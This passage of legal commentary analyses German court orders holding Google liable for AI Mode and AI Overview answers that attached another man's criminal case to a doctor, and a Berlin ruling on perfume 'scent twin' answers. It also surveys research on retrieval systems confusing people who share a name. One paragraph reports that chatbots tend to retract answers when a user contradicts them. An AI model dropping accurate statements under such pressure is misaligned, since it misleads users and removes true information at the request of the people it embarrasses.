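The doctor complained to Google by letter and email on the day he learned of the answer, explaining the mistake and asking for the text to be deleted. Google replied that it had reviewed the complaint and would take no action, Xataka reports, citing the German legal news service Beck-Aktuell. The refusal came on 15 September, and the doctor's lawyers sent a formal warning letter the same day, but this also achieved nothing. The court issued its order (file number 8 O 268/26) on 24 September, 27 days after the colleague's tip.

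In Aachen, Google had looked at the complaint and decided to leave the text unchanged, although the linked sources did not mention the doctor. This put Google in a weaker position than in Munich, where it could at least claim that some checking had taken place.

The court prohibited three versions of the answer. According to Pfitzer, a further search with additional terms turned up similar texts after the warning letter. If any of the three versions came from that search, the order covers wording that Google had not seen when it refused to act. The 2013 autocomplete ruling would support this, because it requires a company that knows of one infringement to prevent further ones of the same kind.

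### Why the statements counted as facts

The court classified the texts as statements of fact because evidence can show whether an employer has suspended or dismissed someone and whether a court has convicted him. It found that they violated the doctor's personality right and based the order on sections 823 and 1004 of the Civil Code, the same provisions the Munich court had used.

The Aachen judges did not have to address the most contestable part of the Munich reasoning. As Haufe's *Google ist für KI-generierte Texte unmittelbar verantwortlich* emphasises, the Munich court saw the accusation of dubious business practices mainly as an opinion. It therefore had to explain how much protection an opinion written by software deserves. A false report of a criminal conviction requires no such explanation, so the Aachen order neither supports nor contradicts the Munich court's view of machine-made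 opinions.

The doctor had to make it credible that the statements were untrue, and he did so with a sworn statement. The judges added that they themselves knew the criminal proceedings had been against someone else. Search Engine Journal reports that the court could confirm this from its own records. German civil procedure allows a court to rely on knowledge from its official work without taking evidence.

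A full trial in Munich could in theory still have found a connection between the companies. It is hard to imagine a trial finding that the doctor was the defendant in a criminal case when the court can identify the real defendant. The judges themselves knew only about that case, though. Pfitzer mentions no evidence except the sworn statement for the falsity of the claims about the doctor's employment. But those claims were part of the same story about the other man, so once the judges knew that the central part was about somebody else, they had little reason to believe the rest.

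Even here, the court did not confirm that every detail in AI Mode's story was true of the other man, because it did not need to.

The doctor was also lucky that the court knew about the criminal case. Judges elsewhere in Germany might never have heard of it and would have had to rely on his sworn statement. Google had no access to the court's records, so the court still had to explain how the company could have discovered the mistake.

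### What the judges took from Munich

The court held that AI Mode creates new statements by evaluating and connecting information from various sources, rather than just compiling or linking other people's content. Because Google provides this function, the court held it responsible for the answers. The judges cited the Munich judgment on this point and for the view that Google can check such statements, at least by comparing them with the pages they are based on.

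This reasoning extends easily from AI Overviews to AI Mode, which also writes its own text using an algorithm that Google alone controls. If anything, an AI Mode answer looks less like a search result, because an overview at least sits above a list of links. The Munich judges had already rejected an argument about AI Overviews similar to one Google might make here, namely that people who choose AI Mode know they are reading machine-written text and treat it with caution.

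The law firm Löffel Abrar expects the decision to help companies too. In the firm's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, the lawyer Sebastian Laoutoumai concedes that the court did not rule on companies, but he thinks its argument also applies to invented criminal proceedings, scandals or business relationships. That seems right, and the Munich publishers had already won on such reasoning. The Aachen decision was new in extending it to a private individual, which was the easier step because individuals have the stronger personality right.

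Like the Munich judgment, the Aachen order leaves open whether an answer's form alone makes it Google's own statement. For example, if AI Mode accurately repeated a newspaper report that named the wrong man, Google might be responsible as the author of the statement or only as someone who spread the newspaper's mistake. The order does not settle which.

### The suggestion that Google question its own AI

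The judges thought Google could easily have checked the answer. In the passage Pfitzer sets out, they reasoned that if Google had confronted its own AI with the doctor's objections, it would have concluded that the statements were false. Löffel Abrar describes this more cautiously, as one conceivable check that the court considered possible and reasonable to expect.

The remark addresses the main reason the 2018 ruling on search results was lenient, which was that the operator could not hear the author's side. An AI Mode answer has no outside author to hear. Google had the text, the linked articles and the doctor's explanation, and could easily have given them to a language model to check. The model would plausibly have detected the error, as Google's system apparently did in later versions of the Munich overview.

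However, the method is an unreliable way to find out the truth, because chatbots tend to change their answers when a user contradicts them. A man whom a court had actually convicted could send Google the same complaint, and the model might label the accurate account of his case false. If Google deleted everything its AI retracted when challenged, it would remove true information at the request of the people it embarrasses. The Federal Court of Justice warned against this kind of "overblocking" in 2018.

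The suggestion works better if the question is narrowed to whether any of the linked articles names the doctor. A model can answer that by pointing to a passage, and an employee can verify the answer in a few minutes. This comes close to the comparison with sources that the Munich judges had demanded. If no article names him, Google had no basis for attaching his name to the accusation. For a publisher, that is reason enough to take the accusation down, even though it does not prove the doctor innocent, since an article may be about a person it does not name.

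Neither Pfitzer nor Löffel Abrar mentions anyone trying the experiment. The judges stated its outcome with confidence, and Google had no opportunity to dispute it. Since the system generates a new text for every query, it might have produced an answer supporting the doctor on the first attempt and repeated the accusation on the second. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what Google's AI would have answered, and is best read as an argument about how much effort Google could have made.

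In Search Engine Journal, Forrester bases a forecast on the remark. He writes that such a verification step would take computing power and time on every answer, and he expects platforms to introduce it first for the queries most likely to lead to litigation. The court, however, was describing how to handle a complaint, since Google can put a person's objections to its AI only after that person has objected. The judges did not ask for a check on every answer before publication, which would be a far heavier obligation, though Forrester's forecast may still be a sensible prediction about the industry.

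### Direct or indirect disturber

Pfitzer and Löffel Abrar report that the court held Google liable as a "disturber". Neither specifies whether the court meant a direct or an indirect disturber, and Pfitzer's definition covers both. Forrester, however, writes that the courts in Munich and Aachen treated AI answers as the platform's own statements, and Xataka describes the Aachen order the same way.

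Lawyers often use the general term "disturber" when the type of disturber does not affect the result, so the bare word is not a sign that the Aachen judges were more lenient than their colleagues. Haufe also uses it in a heading about the Munich judgment, although the Munich judges, as quoted by Sonntagsblatt, expressly called Google an "unmittelbare Störerin" (direct disturber).

The reasoning the court borrowed from Munich points towards direct liability. If AI Mode produced a new statement and Google is responsible because it provides AI Mode, Google committed the infringement itself. Google could be an indirect disturber only if someone else had committed the infringement, and the newspapers had not written about the doctor. Pfitzer advises victims to consider whether action against the source pages might be the better strategy, but this doctor could not have complained about articles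 that never mentioned him.

Other parts of the order fit a duty that begins when someone complains. The judges stressed that the doctor had pointed out the error twice, first in his own request and then through the warning letter, and they found that Google had actively refused to act. They also assumed a complaint had arrived when they remarked on questioning the AI. An order to stop does not require fault, so if Google were liable as any author is, the court would not have needed Google's knowledge or refusals to justify the order.

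Commentators give these findings different weight. Pfitzer presents Google's knowledge as an additional reason for liability, alongside its responsibility for providing AI Mode. Löffel Abrar makes it sound like a condition, with Google liable if the AI produces an unlawful factual statement of its own and Google fails to remedy it despite a specific notice. The emphasis on the complaints does not prove that Löffel Abrar is right, because a cautious judge may include a second reason simply to make an order harder to overturn. But that emphasis makes it risky to cite the order as holding that Google is liable from the moment a false answer appears.

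The two positions are also easier to reconcile than they look, because the autocomplete ruling had already treated suggestions as Google's own content while imposing a duty that began only on notice. The Aachen order fits that model well. Forrester is therefore right that the court treated the answer as Google's own statement, but this does not determine when Google's liability begins. His forecast combines a notice rule with treating AI answers as ordinary search results, but a notice rule does not require that treatment.

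The doctor would probably have won even if Google were only an indirect disturber. Under LG München I (2024), which concerned a doctor's complaint about a review on an online portal, a company that hosts other people's posts has a duty to check once a complaint is so specific that the infringement would be easy to recognise if the complainant's account were correct. The Aachen doctor had told Google which text was wrong and why. If his account was correct, there was no need for a delicate balancing of interests, because nobody has to tolerate a false report that a court has convicted them.

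The doctor might have won even under the stricter rule for search results, since the Federal Court of Justice lists obvious confusion of two people as one of its examples. Google could have argued that it could not tell from a letter whether he was innocent, but that argument would have been more persuasive if the articles linked under the answer had named him.

The order is therefore a solid precedent for someone who has complained to Google, explained the problem clearly, and been refused. It is a much weaker precedent for someone who goes to court without complaining first, because the judges did not need to decide that question on these facts.

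### An order that Google can still challenge

The court acted without hearing Google because anybody could call up the answer and because it could seriously damage the doctor's professional reputation, Löffel Abrar reports. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2018 that a defendant in a dispute over published statements must normally have had a chance to respond, although a reply to a warning letter can be enough. Google had used its chance to say that it would take no action, and had given the judges no legal argument to consider.

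The Aachen judges knew the objections Google had raised in Munich only from the Munich court's rejection of them. Their agreement with that court therefore carries less weight than it would if they had heard Google's lawyers themselves.

Google can lodge an objection ("Widerspruch") with the Aachen court, which must then hold a hearing and decide by judgment whether to uphold the order. An appeal is possible only after that judgment, though Xataka writes simply that Google can appeal. The appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, which also heard the autocomplete and search results cases.

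No objection appears to have been reported by early December 2026, but the law sets no fixed deadline for one, so Google has not necessarily accepted the order. Google can also ask the court to make the doctor bring an ordinary action within a set period, and the court can lift the order if he does not. It could instead accept the order as final, or settle as it reportedly did with the Munich publishers.

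The doctor has not received any damages. To get them, he would have to sue separately and show that Google was at fault, which he did not have to do to get the order. Google's refusals would help him show fault, since it left the answer online after receiving a detailed explanation of the error. He may also have claims under data protection law.

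## How correct facts become a false answer

Neither court had to find out how Google's system went wrong. But the general design of these systems is public, and they can attach a fact to the wrong person at almost every stage. In Search Engine Journal, Forrester calls the result "entity conflation", which means treating two people or companies as one and reporting facts about one as facts about the other.

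### From the query to the links

Suppose somebody types a person's name and the word "dismissal" into Google, and an AI Overview appears. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that a customised version of Google's language model Gemini works with the ordinary ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things, to write these overviews. The model writes from pages that a search has just found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

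The system therefore begins by looking for suitable pages. Modern search engines match meaning as well as words, so a page can rank highly because it has the right profession, town and event, even if the name is missing. Names are also an imperfect guide because many people share them. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested this problem on scientific papers, comparing 1,400 whose short names also belonged to other papers with 1,400 that had unique names. With the same type of clue, the search did worse on the shared names by 25.7 percentage points.

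Next, the system picks out the passages that fit the query best. Research systems often cut pages into pieces of about 100 words. A newspaper usually names a person once, near the top, and then writes "the 54-year-old" or "the defendant", so a passage from the middle of the article may not show whom it is about. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes a search system, built for a research competition, that used a language model to infer which names belonged to passages that did not contain them. Just under half of the links between names and passages came from such inferences. This is a sensible fix, but each inference is a guess about identity that the system makes before anyone has typed a query. Google's system may work differently.

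The model then receives the query and the passages as one long text and writes an answer. Nothing in this step forces it to track whom each fact is about. The query contains one name, and the natural reply is a few paragraphs about one person, with "he" or "she" in most sentences.

Finally, the system adds links to the answer. A link beside a sentence about a suspension will lead to a page about a suspension, which looks like confirmation. The user might not have seen that page in an ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

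### Reports without a name

The German press's habit of withholding defendants' names may make the error more likely. Neither court examined this hypothesis, and the experiments described below do not test it. A trial report might give the defendant's profession, age and former employer but no name. The query supplies a name, and other pages give a profession and an employer but don't explain why the person left. A model writing one continuous answer can easily connect the trial report to the named person.

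Forrester makes a similar guess, but his starts from a gap in someone's public record. He suspects that when an event is unexplained, such as a departure without a stated reason, the system supplies the nearest plausible explanation, even if it belongs to somebody else. He says this is his own opinion and concedes that he cannot show it happened inside AI Mode.

*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of how AI search agents fail, includes a case that shows how readily a system can attach a name to an anonymous description. An agent was asked for the surname of someone who had dreamt of living in America and had a degree in economics. It found a snippet about a South Sudanese person on a crossword-solving site, searched for a South Sudanese economist, and answered with the surname of one. This is a single case, and the agent was looking for a name, whereas AI Mode already had one.

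A proper test would give a system the same articles twice, once with the defendant's name and once without, and count how often it accuses the person in the query. If the hypothesis is right, leaving out the name protects the defendant but puts colleagues who resemble him at some risk. The hypothesis cannot be the whole explanation, because the other companies in the Munich overview were named.

### An invented example

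In a hypothetical case, Max Mustermann (a placeholder name used on German specimen forms) was head of finance at a town's public utility until he left in March. The utility's head of purchasing had taken bribes. A user searches for Mustermann's name, the utility and "dismissal", and the system retrieves six pages. Page 1 is a press release about Mustermann's departure, and page 2 is a trade magazine profile of him. Pages 3 to 6 are news reports about the head of purchasing, but they don't give his name or exact job.

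The system writes five sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Page | Content of that page |
|---|---|---|
| The utility suspended Mustermann in February after an internal audit. | 3 | The utility suspended a senior manager in February after an internal audit. |
| Prosecutors charged him with taking bribes from a builder. | 4 | Prosecutors charged a manager of the utility with taking bribes from a builder. |
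| In June a court gave him a suspended sentence of eleven months. | 5 | In June a court gave the manager a suspended sentence of eleven months. |
| It also ordered him to pay 20,000 euros to charity. | 5 | The court also ordered the manager to pay 20,000 euros to charity. |
| He later settled a dispute with the utility over his dismissal. | 6 | The manager and the utility settled their dispute over his dismissal. |

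All five sentences are true about the head of purchasing but false about Mustermann. The two pages about Mustermann contributed little more than his name and the fact that he had left.

A checker that takes the sentences one at a time could easily approve all of them. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests language models as citation checkers and includes the instructions they were given. The models must check whether the facts, numbers and dates in a text appear on the linked page, whether they match, and whether anything contradicts them. The instructions don't separately ask whom the page is about. Four of the five sentences about Mustermann refer to him only as "him" or "he", and everything else in them matches. The opening sentence is more likely to fail because it gives his name, which page 3 does not contain. A strict checker would reject it, since the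 instructions also count missing facts as unsupported, but a lenient one could approve it because the page describes a senior manager at the same utility and contradicts nothing in the sentence.

The result changes if the checker first identifies who each page is about. Pages 1 and 2 are about Mustermann and mention no crime. Pages 3 to 6 are about an unnamed manager, and nothing on them connects him with the finance department. No page about Mustermann supports any of the five sentences, so all five fail the check.

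The judges in Munich and Aachen assumed that Google could find such errors by comparing an answer with its sources. That is true only if Google checks that both refer to the same person, as well as comparing the wording.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) measures the difference with two scores. FActScore, an existing measure, splits a text into short factual claims and calculates the share of them that the reference material supports. The paper's version, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then picks the real person who best fits each group and counts a claim only if the material about that person supports it.

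On a lenient reading, the answer about Mustermann has a FActScore of 5/5. Checked only against the pages about him, it scores 0/5. When picking the best fit, the checker has to use the name that the reader saw. The five claims fit the head of purchasing much better than they fit Mustermann, so if the checker chose the head of purchasing, the answer would score 5/5 again.

### Moved facts, invented links and missing facts

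In Mustermann's case, the system moved true facts to the wrong person. The Aachen answer appears to have made the same kind of error. The main error in Munich was an invented link between companies. In principle, an invented link is easier to detect, because even a sentence-by-sentence check should find that it has no source. But the link may not have its own sentence. One of the Munich overviews put the other companies' names in brackets, which a checker that splits text into claims might miss. Once the system has linked two companies, it can also move facts between them. The Munich overview did this with the accusation about invoices after telephone calls, which came from an article about somebody else.

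An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, even when it describes the right person. Suppose prosecutors once charged Mustermann himself with fraud and the court acquitted him a year later. An answer that reports the charge but omits the acquittal would pass both checks, because every sentence is true and comes from a page about him. To catch the omission, a checker would have to search those pages for important facts missing from the answer.

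German law can treat an answer as false even if every fact in it is accurate. The Federal Court of Justice counts a deliberately incomplete report as an untrue statement of fact if readers draw a damaging conclusion that the missing fact would have made less likely. The courts also recognise hidden statements, which readers find between the lines, but only if the text makes that conclusion hard to avoid, rather than merely allowing readers to draw it from true facts.

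The word "deliberately" is hard to apply when software has written the text, because nobody decided to leave out the acquittal. A court could ignore this and consider only the effect on readers, since an order to stop does not require fault. It could also treat the omission as deliberate once the person concerned has told Google about the acquittal and Google leaves the answer unchanged. The Munich and Aachen courts did not have to choose, because the statements before them were themselves false or unproven.

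### Experiments with shared names

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) is a test built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list entities (people, places and things) that share a name. It has 36,098 questions about 102,624 entities, and each question comes with passages about different entities with the same name. A complete answer gives every fact with the right entity, while a "merged" answer combines the facts as if they were about a single entity. Asked about Senator Grundy's time in the US Senate, one model treated two men who served a century apart as one, replying that he had served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

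The models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when given a single relevant passage, but below 0.5 when given passages about several bearers. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and requires both the fact and the right bearer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave a complete answer to 58% of the questions when shown two good examples first, and to about 38% without them.

Chiang and Lee asked models to write biographies for shared names, using five retrieved passages each time. One biography had Dick Hanley born in 1936 and dead in 1970, which combined the birth of a swimmer with the death of a man from American football. Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models:

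| Model | Claims with support somewhere | Claims with support for the right person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu (13B) | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama did better than Tulu on the ordinary check because it copied more from the passages, but worse on the check for the right person because Tulu was better at telling the people apart. Staying close to the sources therefore doesn't prevent this error. ChatGPT did best, largely because it tended to write a separate biography for each person it found.

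The number of pages about each person also matters. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests models on RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with an average of 5.53 documents each, some of them wrong or irrelevant. An answer counts only if it contains every correct reply and none of the planted errors. The best score was 34.4%, from a method that gives each document to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate. Giving all the documents to the same model at once worked almost as well, scoring 32.6%.

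In another experiment with 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept one page for one correct answer and increased the number of pages for another from one to three. The simple method's performance fell by up to 8% because the model increasingly gave only the answer supported by more pages. In the invented example, four pages about the head of purchasing outweighed two about Mustermann in much the same way. The experiment offers only partial support because its models dropped the less common answer but did not attach the more common one to the wrong person.

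These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones still make the error. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested four models, acting as shopping and customer service agents, for claims about the chosen product or customer record that its own data did not support. Every model made such claims in every field, in between 0.4% and 54.1% of runs. That range includes two other kinds of error, such as treating a customer's wish as a feature of the product. In the telecoms tasks, however, every error by Qwen (54.1% of runs) and Llama (27.4%) consisted of facts that belonged to another entity.

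The study also tested ways of detecting these claims. FActScore scored 58.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A detector that reads the model's internal state just before it writes a claim scored 96.2 on the shopping tasks. The usual error in these tasks was to present the customer's wishes as features of the product. Depending on the model, between a quarter and almost half of the faulty shopping runs still counted as successes because the agent had completed the task correctly.

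Two other studies from October 2026 found the same pattern in different material. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tested three methods of answering questions about US company filings, including some about people who shared a surname. In 180 attempts, it found six confident falsehoods. All six confused people with the same surname, and all came from text-to-SQL, a method in which the model turns a question into a query for a relational database. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) identified 53 numbers without proper support in papers written by AI research agents. Of these, 47 were real numbers from the wrong experiment, run or measure. When a system has plenty of real material to use, putting a fact in the wrong place seems to be a more common mistake than making one up.

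None of these experiments shows how often AI Mode confuses two private individuals. Most also gave the models better information than a German trial report would, because Wikipedia passages come with their subject's full name.

### How accurate AI Overviews are

The best-known accuracy figure comes from Oumi, an AI company that tested AI Overviews for The New York Times. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the article, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The test used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91%.

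Over the same period, the share of correct answers with links that did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Google also gave wrong answers when the linked source was right. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma had entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it answered that there was no record of it, but linked to the organisation's own list, which included him.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI, which can make mistakes. The objection about real searches is fair, but Google's answers about private individuals may be no more accurate than its answers on the test, because the web has far less about the finance director of a small-town utility than about Yo-Yo Ma.

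Xu and colleagues tested searches closer to ordinary use, entering 55,393 trending queries from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and for the rest of the unsupported claims, the researchers found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve. Claims that cited more credible websites were not much more reliable.

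The 11% and the 56% are compatible because Xu's team judged single claims, while Oumi judged whole answers, which fail if even one claim lacks support. Neither figure measures how often answers confuse identities, and both studies could miss such cases. A study that checks whether a page supports a claim might have counted Mustermann's suspended sentence as supported.

The click figures Forrester cites measure users' behaviour, not the accuracy of AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing data of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. The sample covers nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Pew found that about 58% of the participants saw at least one AI summary that month.

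Pew found fewer clicks on searches with a summary, but its comparison cannot show that the summaries caused the drop. Google shows them for certain kinds of queries, and people might have clicked less on those anyway. Xu's team also cites a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Summaries therefore probably keep people from opening the pages, but this evidence does not show how many readers believe what they have read.

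### A court reporter and a solar company

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau entered his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it would present his culture blog. The Decoder reported that Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient, and an undertaker who had exploited grieving women. These descriptions were of defendants whose trials Bernklau had covered as a court reporter, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. Copilot also gave out his contact details. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft tried to remove the false statements, but they came back. No court appears to have ruled on the matter.

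Bernklau's name was on the articles because he had written them. If Google checked only whether a linked page contains the name in the query, it would catch the Aachen error but not this one. The check would also have to distinguish a page's subject from its author. The case may also fit the hypothesis about missing names. If the articles did not name the defendants, Bernklau's byline could have been the only full name on the page.

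In the American case, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some told the company they had read on Google that it had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued Wolf River. The attorney general had taken action against several other solar companies, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). As in Aachen, the proceedings were real but involved somebody else. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, Wolf River's complaint states that none of the linked websites reported such a lawsuit against the company.

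The company and four of its officers sued Google for defamation in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Their claim covers autocomplete as well as the AI Overview (Minnesota Lawyer, *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims*, 2025). Google had the case moved to a federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had acted too late (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). A letter claiming more than $24 million in damages had already put Google on notice that it could go to federal court. After almost two years, no court appears to have decided whether Google is liable.

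Unlike the Aachen doctor, Wolf River has to prove fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American defamation law requires it, typically in the form of at least negligence. The maker of a language model could be at fault if a defective design produced the false statement, or if the maker kept publishing the statement after it had reason to know that it was false. A complaint therefore matters about as much as it does in Germany. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a suit by the radio host Mark Walters, partly because he had not shown negligence. It is also uncertain whether Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, covers text written by a model. No American court had squarely decided that question when Forrester wrote about the German cases in October 2026.

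## Berlin: AI answers treated as search results in a perfume trademark case

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, the regional court LG Berlin II described AI Overviews in nearly opposite terms. It saw AI Overviews and AI Mode as merely a new format for search results, and held that Google does not present the answers as its own or steer their content. The court did not mention the Munich judgment, and its case was about perfume trademarks, not false statements about anybody.

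### The request for "scent twins"

The applicant belongs to a group that makes perfumes and cosmetics and sells them through selected dealers. The owners of several EU perfume trademarks had authorised it to enforce the marks in its own name. It objected to AI answers about "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins, usually called dupes in English), which are cheaper perfumes that imitate the smell of well-known ones.

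A user who typed "nenne mir Duftzwillinge" (name some scent twins) got an explanation of the term, followed by well-known examples and brands that sell them. If the user added the name of one of the applicant's perfumes, the answer listed sellers of imitations of that perfume and linked to their websites. AI Overviews and AI Mode both did this. For some queries, Google also showed ads for the branded perfume and for imitations directly above the overview, under the heading "Sponsored products".

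After a warning letter failed, the company applied for an interim injunction on 26 January 2026. It argued that Google controls the algorithms and creates new content with them, or at least adopts other people's content by displaying it prominently without distancing itself from it. Google replied, as it had in Munich, that it only summarised information from third-party websites.

The plaintiff wanted an order for the whole EU, but the judges found they had jurisdiction only over infringements in Germany. Under the EU's trademark regulation, a court can act EU-wide if the defendant has its seat in that court's country, and the Google company in this case has its seat in Dublin. The Munich judges had refused to limit their order to Germany, but they were applying a different regulation, so the two rulings do not conflict on this point.

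### Answers that nobody can reliably repeat

According to the judgment, the system's answers are "nicht sicher wiederholbar" (not reliably repeatable), which also matters in cases that don't involve perfume.

This sentence is in the statement of facts, where German courts record what the parties do not dispute. The judges did not test the system or hear an expert, and their legal reasoning does not depend on this point. The sentence also does not rule out that an old answer will come back.

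The point did have some bearing on how precisely a claimant must describe an answer. Google argued that the application was too vague because it left out the links, the boxes of search results beside the text and the addresses of the linked pages. In Google's view, the alleged infringement consisted of all these combined with the query and the answer. If the judges had agreed, claimants would have had to specify a combination that might never occur again. But the judges did not require the claimant to list the sources, because it wanted its brands kept out of the answers whatever the source.

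### Why the trademark claim failed

A trademark owner cannot forbid every mention of its brand. Article 9 of the regulation applies only to someone who "uses" the mark, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has set two conditions for such use. The user must play an active role and have direct or indirect control over the use, because an order to stop makes sense only against someone who can obey it. The mark must also be part of the user's own commercial communication, meaning that it helps promote the user's business.

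Two of the EU court's decisions help show when an online operator is itself using a trademark. In *Google France* (2010), advertisers had booked other companies' brands as keywords, so that their advertisements appeared when people searched for those brands. The court held that the advertisers were using the marks and that Google had only created the technical conditions for this, even though it earned money from them. *Louboutin* (2022) concerned Amazon, which sells its own goods alongside those of outside traders. The court held that such an operator may itself be using a mark if a reasonably attentive customer would connect the mark with the operator's services. This is more likely if the operator presents all offers in the same way, under its own logo, and also stores and ships the traders' goods.

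The Berlin judges thought AI search should be treated as in *Google France*. They reasoned that a normally informed user recognises an AI answer as a summary of search results because of its many links, extracts and preview images, and, for AI Overviews, also because it appears above the ordinary results. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the content. They added that this would be true even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources, because users do not expect Google to create its own content. This last point is hard to follow, because if users recognise where the content comes from by the links, the court needed some other reason to think they would still know without them.

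The judges also found that Google has no decisive influence on the content of the AI answers. In their view, the content depends only on which published information fits the query, according to patterns the AI has recognised. They contrasted this with a 2018 Federal Court of Justice ruling on a website's internal search engine. That court found that the website's operator was using the trademarks, partly because the operator selected the results by automatically evaluating customers' behaviour and the sellers had no influence on the list.

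This distinction is weak. In both cases a program selects the results automatically, and a perfume blog has no more control over how Google's AI summarises it than a seller had over that list. The Berlin judges had themselves recorded that the model follows the system's instructions for summarising web pages, and the perfume blogs presumably don't write those instructions.

The court's best argument is that hardly anyone who asks Google for a cheaper version of a famous perfume will think its search service has a business connection with the perfumes in the answer. The judges wrote that people expect a search engine to cover as much of the web as possible and would be disappointed if it favoured its business partners. Under *Google France*, payment from advertisers does not make Google a user of the marks, and the judges saw no reason to decide differently just because advertisements appeared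 above some of the AI overviews.

### Why the unfair competition claim failed

The company also relied on German comparative advertising rules, which among other things forbid advertisers to present a product as an imitation of a trademarked one. Because it sued as a competitor, it had to show some competitive connection between its goods or services and Google's. Courts do not require a strong connection.

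The company sells perfume, and Google runs a search engine. The company itself said Google benefited because AI answers made its search engine more attractive than other search engines and platforms. That benefit is unrelated to the perfume market. The judges distinguished a 2015 case about a hotel review portal that also arranged bookings, because that portal competed with the hotels for customers and earned money from the bookings, whereas the links in Google's AI answers are unpaid.

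The second claim relied on a rule that a business can sue someone who promotes the sales of its direct competitors, in this case the makers of imitations, if the promotion is the aim of the conduct and not just a side effect. Google had no contract with the imitation sellers for these mentions, received no payment for them and took no share of the sales. Some sellers may well have been Google's advertising customers, but the advertisements were not part of the AI texts, and the claimant had not shown that the texts favoured advertisers. Such evidence could have helped with both claims, since the judges also relied on its absence when they found that Google did not influence the answers.

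The company lost on every point and has to pay the costs.

### The argument that Berlin contradicts Munich

The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* described the result as the opposite of Munich's and concluded that liability for AI search was still wide open. *LG Berlin*, a post on the German blog Blogspan, also found the two courts' answers diametrically opposed. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) was more measured, saying the two judgments reflect "markedly different views" of the operator's role.

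These commentators agree that there is a conflict but disagree about which court is right. The Decoder thinks the Berlin court's claim about influence probably does not hold up, because the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers are structured and displayed. Grünecker prefers the Berlin ruling. It argues that AI summaries arise from users' queries and outside sources, and that treating each one as the provider's own statement could greatly expand liability and lead providers to suppress too much. It also cites an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as authors of everything their models write. The code is weak support because it is not binding and, as a document about transparency, is unlikely to settle who is liable for a defamatory sentence.

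The case for a contradiction is stronger than these comments suggest, because the Berlin judges went beyond trademark terms and also found that Google neither adopts the content nor visibly takes responsibility for it. The Federal Court of Justice applied the same test to search engines in a 2018 case about insults, and LG München I quoted that test in full. The Berlin and Munich courts thus both asked how an ordinary user would understand the same Google feature, but they reached different answers. The Berlin judges also worded their answer as a description of Google's AI functions in general, so it applies beyond lists of perfumes.

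Even so, the Berlin judges cited neither the 2018 ruling nor the 2013 autocomplete ruling, which supports the opposite view of whose content a program's text is. A court that wants to follow the Berlin decision in a defamation case will have to address both rulings.

### The argument that both can be right

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) considers the judgments "not necessarily contradictory". On its reading, both courts asked whether the AI text still looks like a search result or has become an independent statement. The perfume answers largely stayed within the search results' content, while the Munich overview went beyond it.

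The difference in legal questions is at least as important. A magazine that publishes an article about cheap alternatives to famous perfumes is responsible for that article, and a perfume maker could sue if the article falsely accused it of fraud. But the magazine is not selling perfume, and naming the brands does not suggest that it is. Google could likewise be the author of an AI answer without using the trademarks that appear in it.

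The two claimants also differed in whom else they could pursue. The trademark lawyer David Bridgeman (2026), in *When an AI Search Engine Mentions Your Brand, Who Is Actually Speaking?*, suggests that brand owners may now have to focus on the websites that supply the material. A perfume company can do that because the comparisons appear on those websites. The Munich publishers had no such website to pursue because the link was invented. The Decoder also points out this difference, although it speaks of a contradiction.

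The Berlin judges also did not decide what Google must do after a complaint. The perfume company had sent a warning letter, but it stated three times in its written submissions that its case was not about whether Google had wrongly failed to act on third parties' infringements once it knew of them. The ruling therefore does not help Google against the Munich court's demand that it check a disputed answer against its sources, which Grünecker thinks may matter more to search engines than the dispute about authorship.

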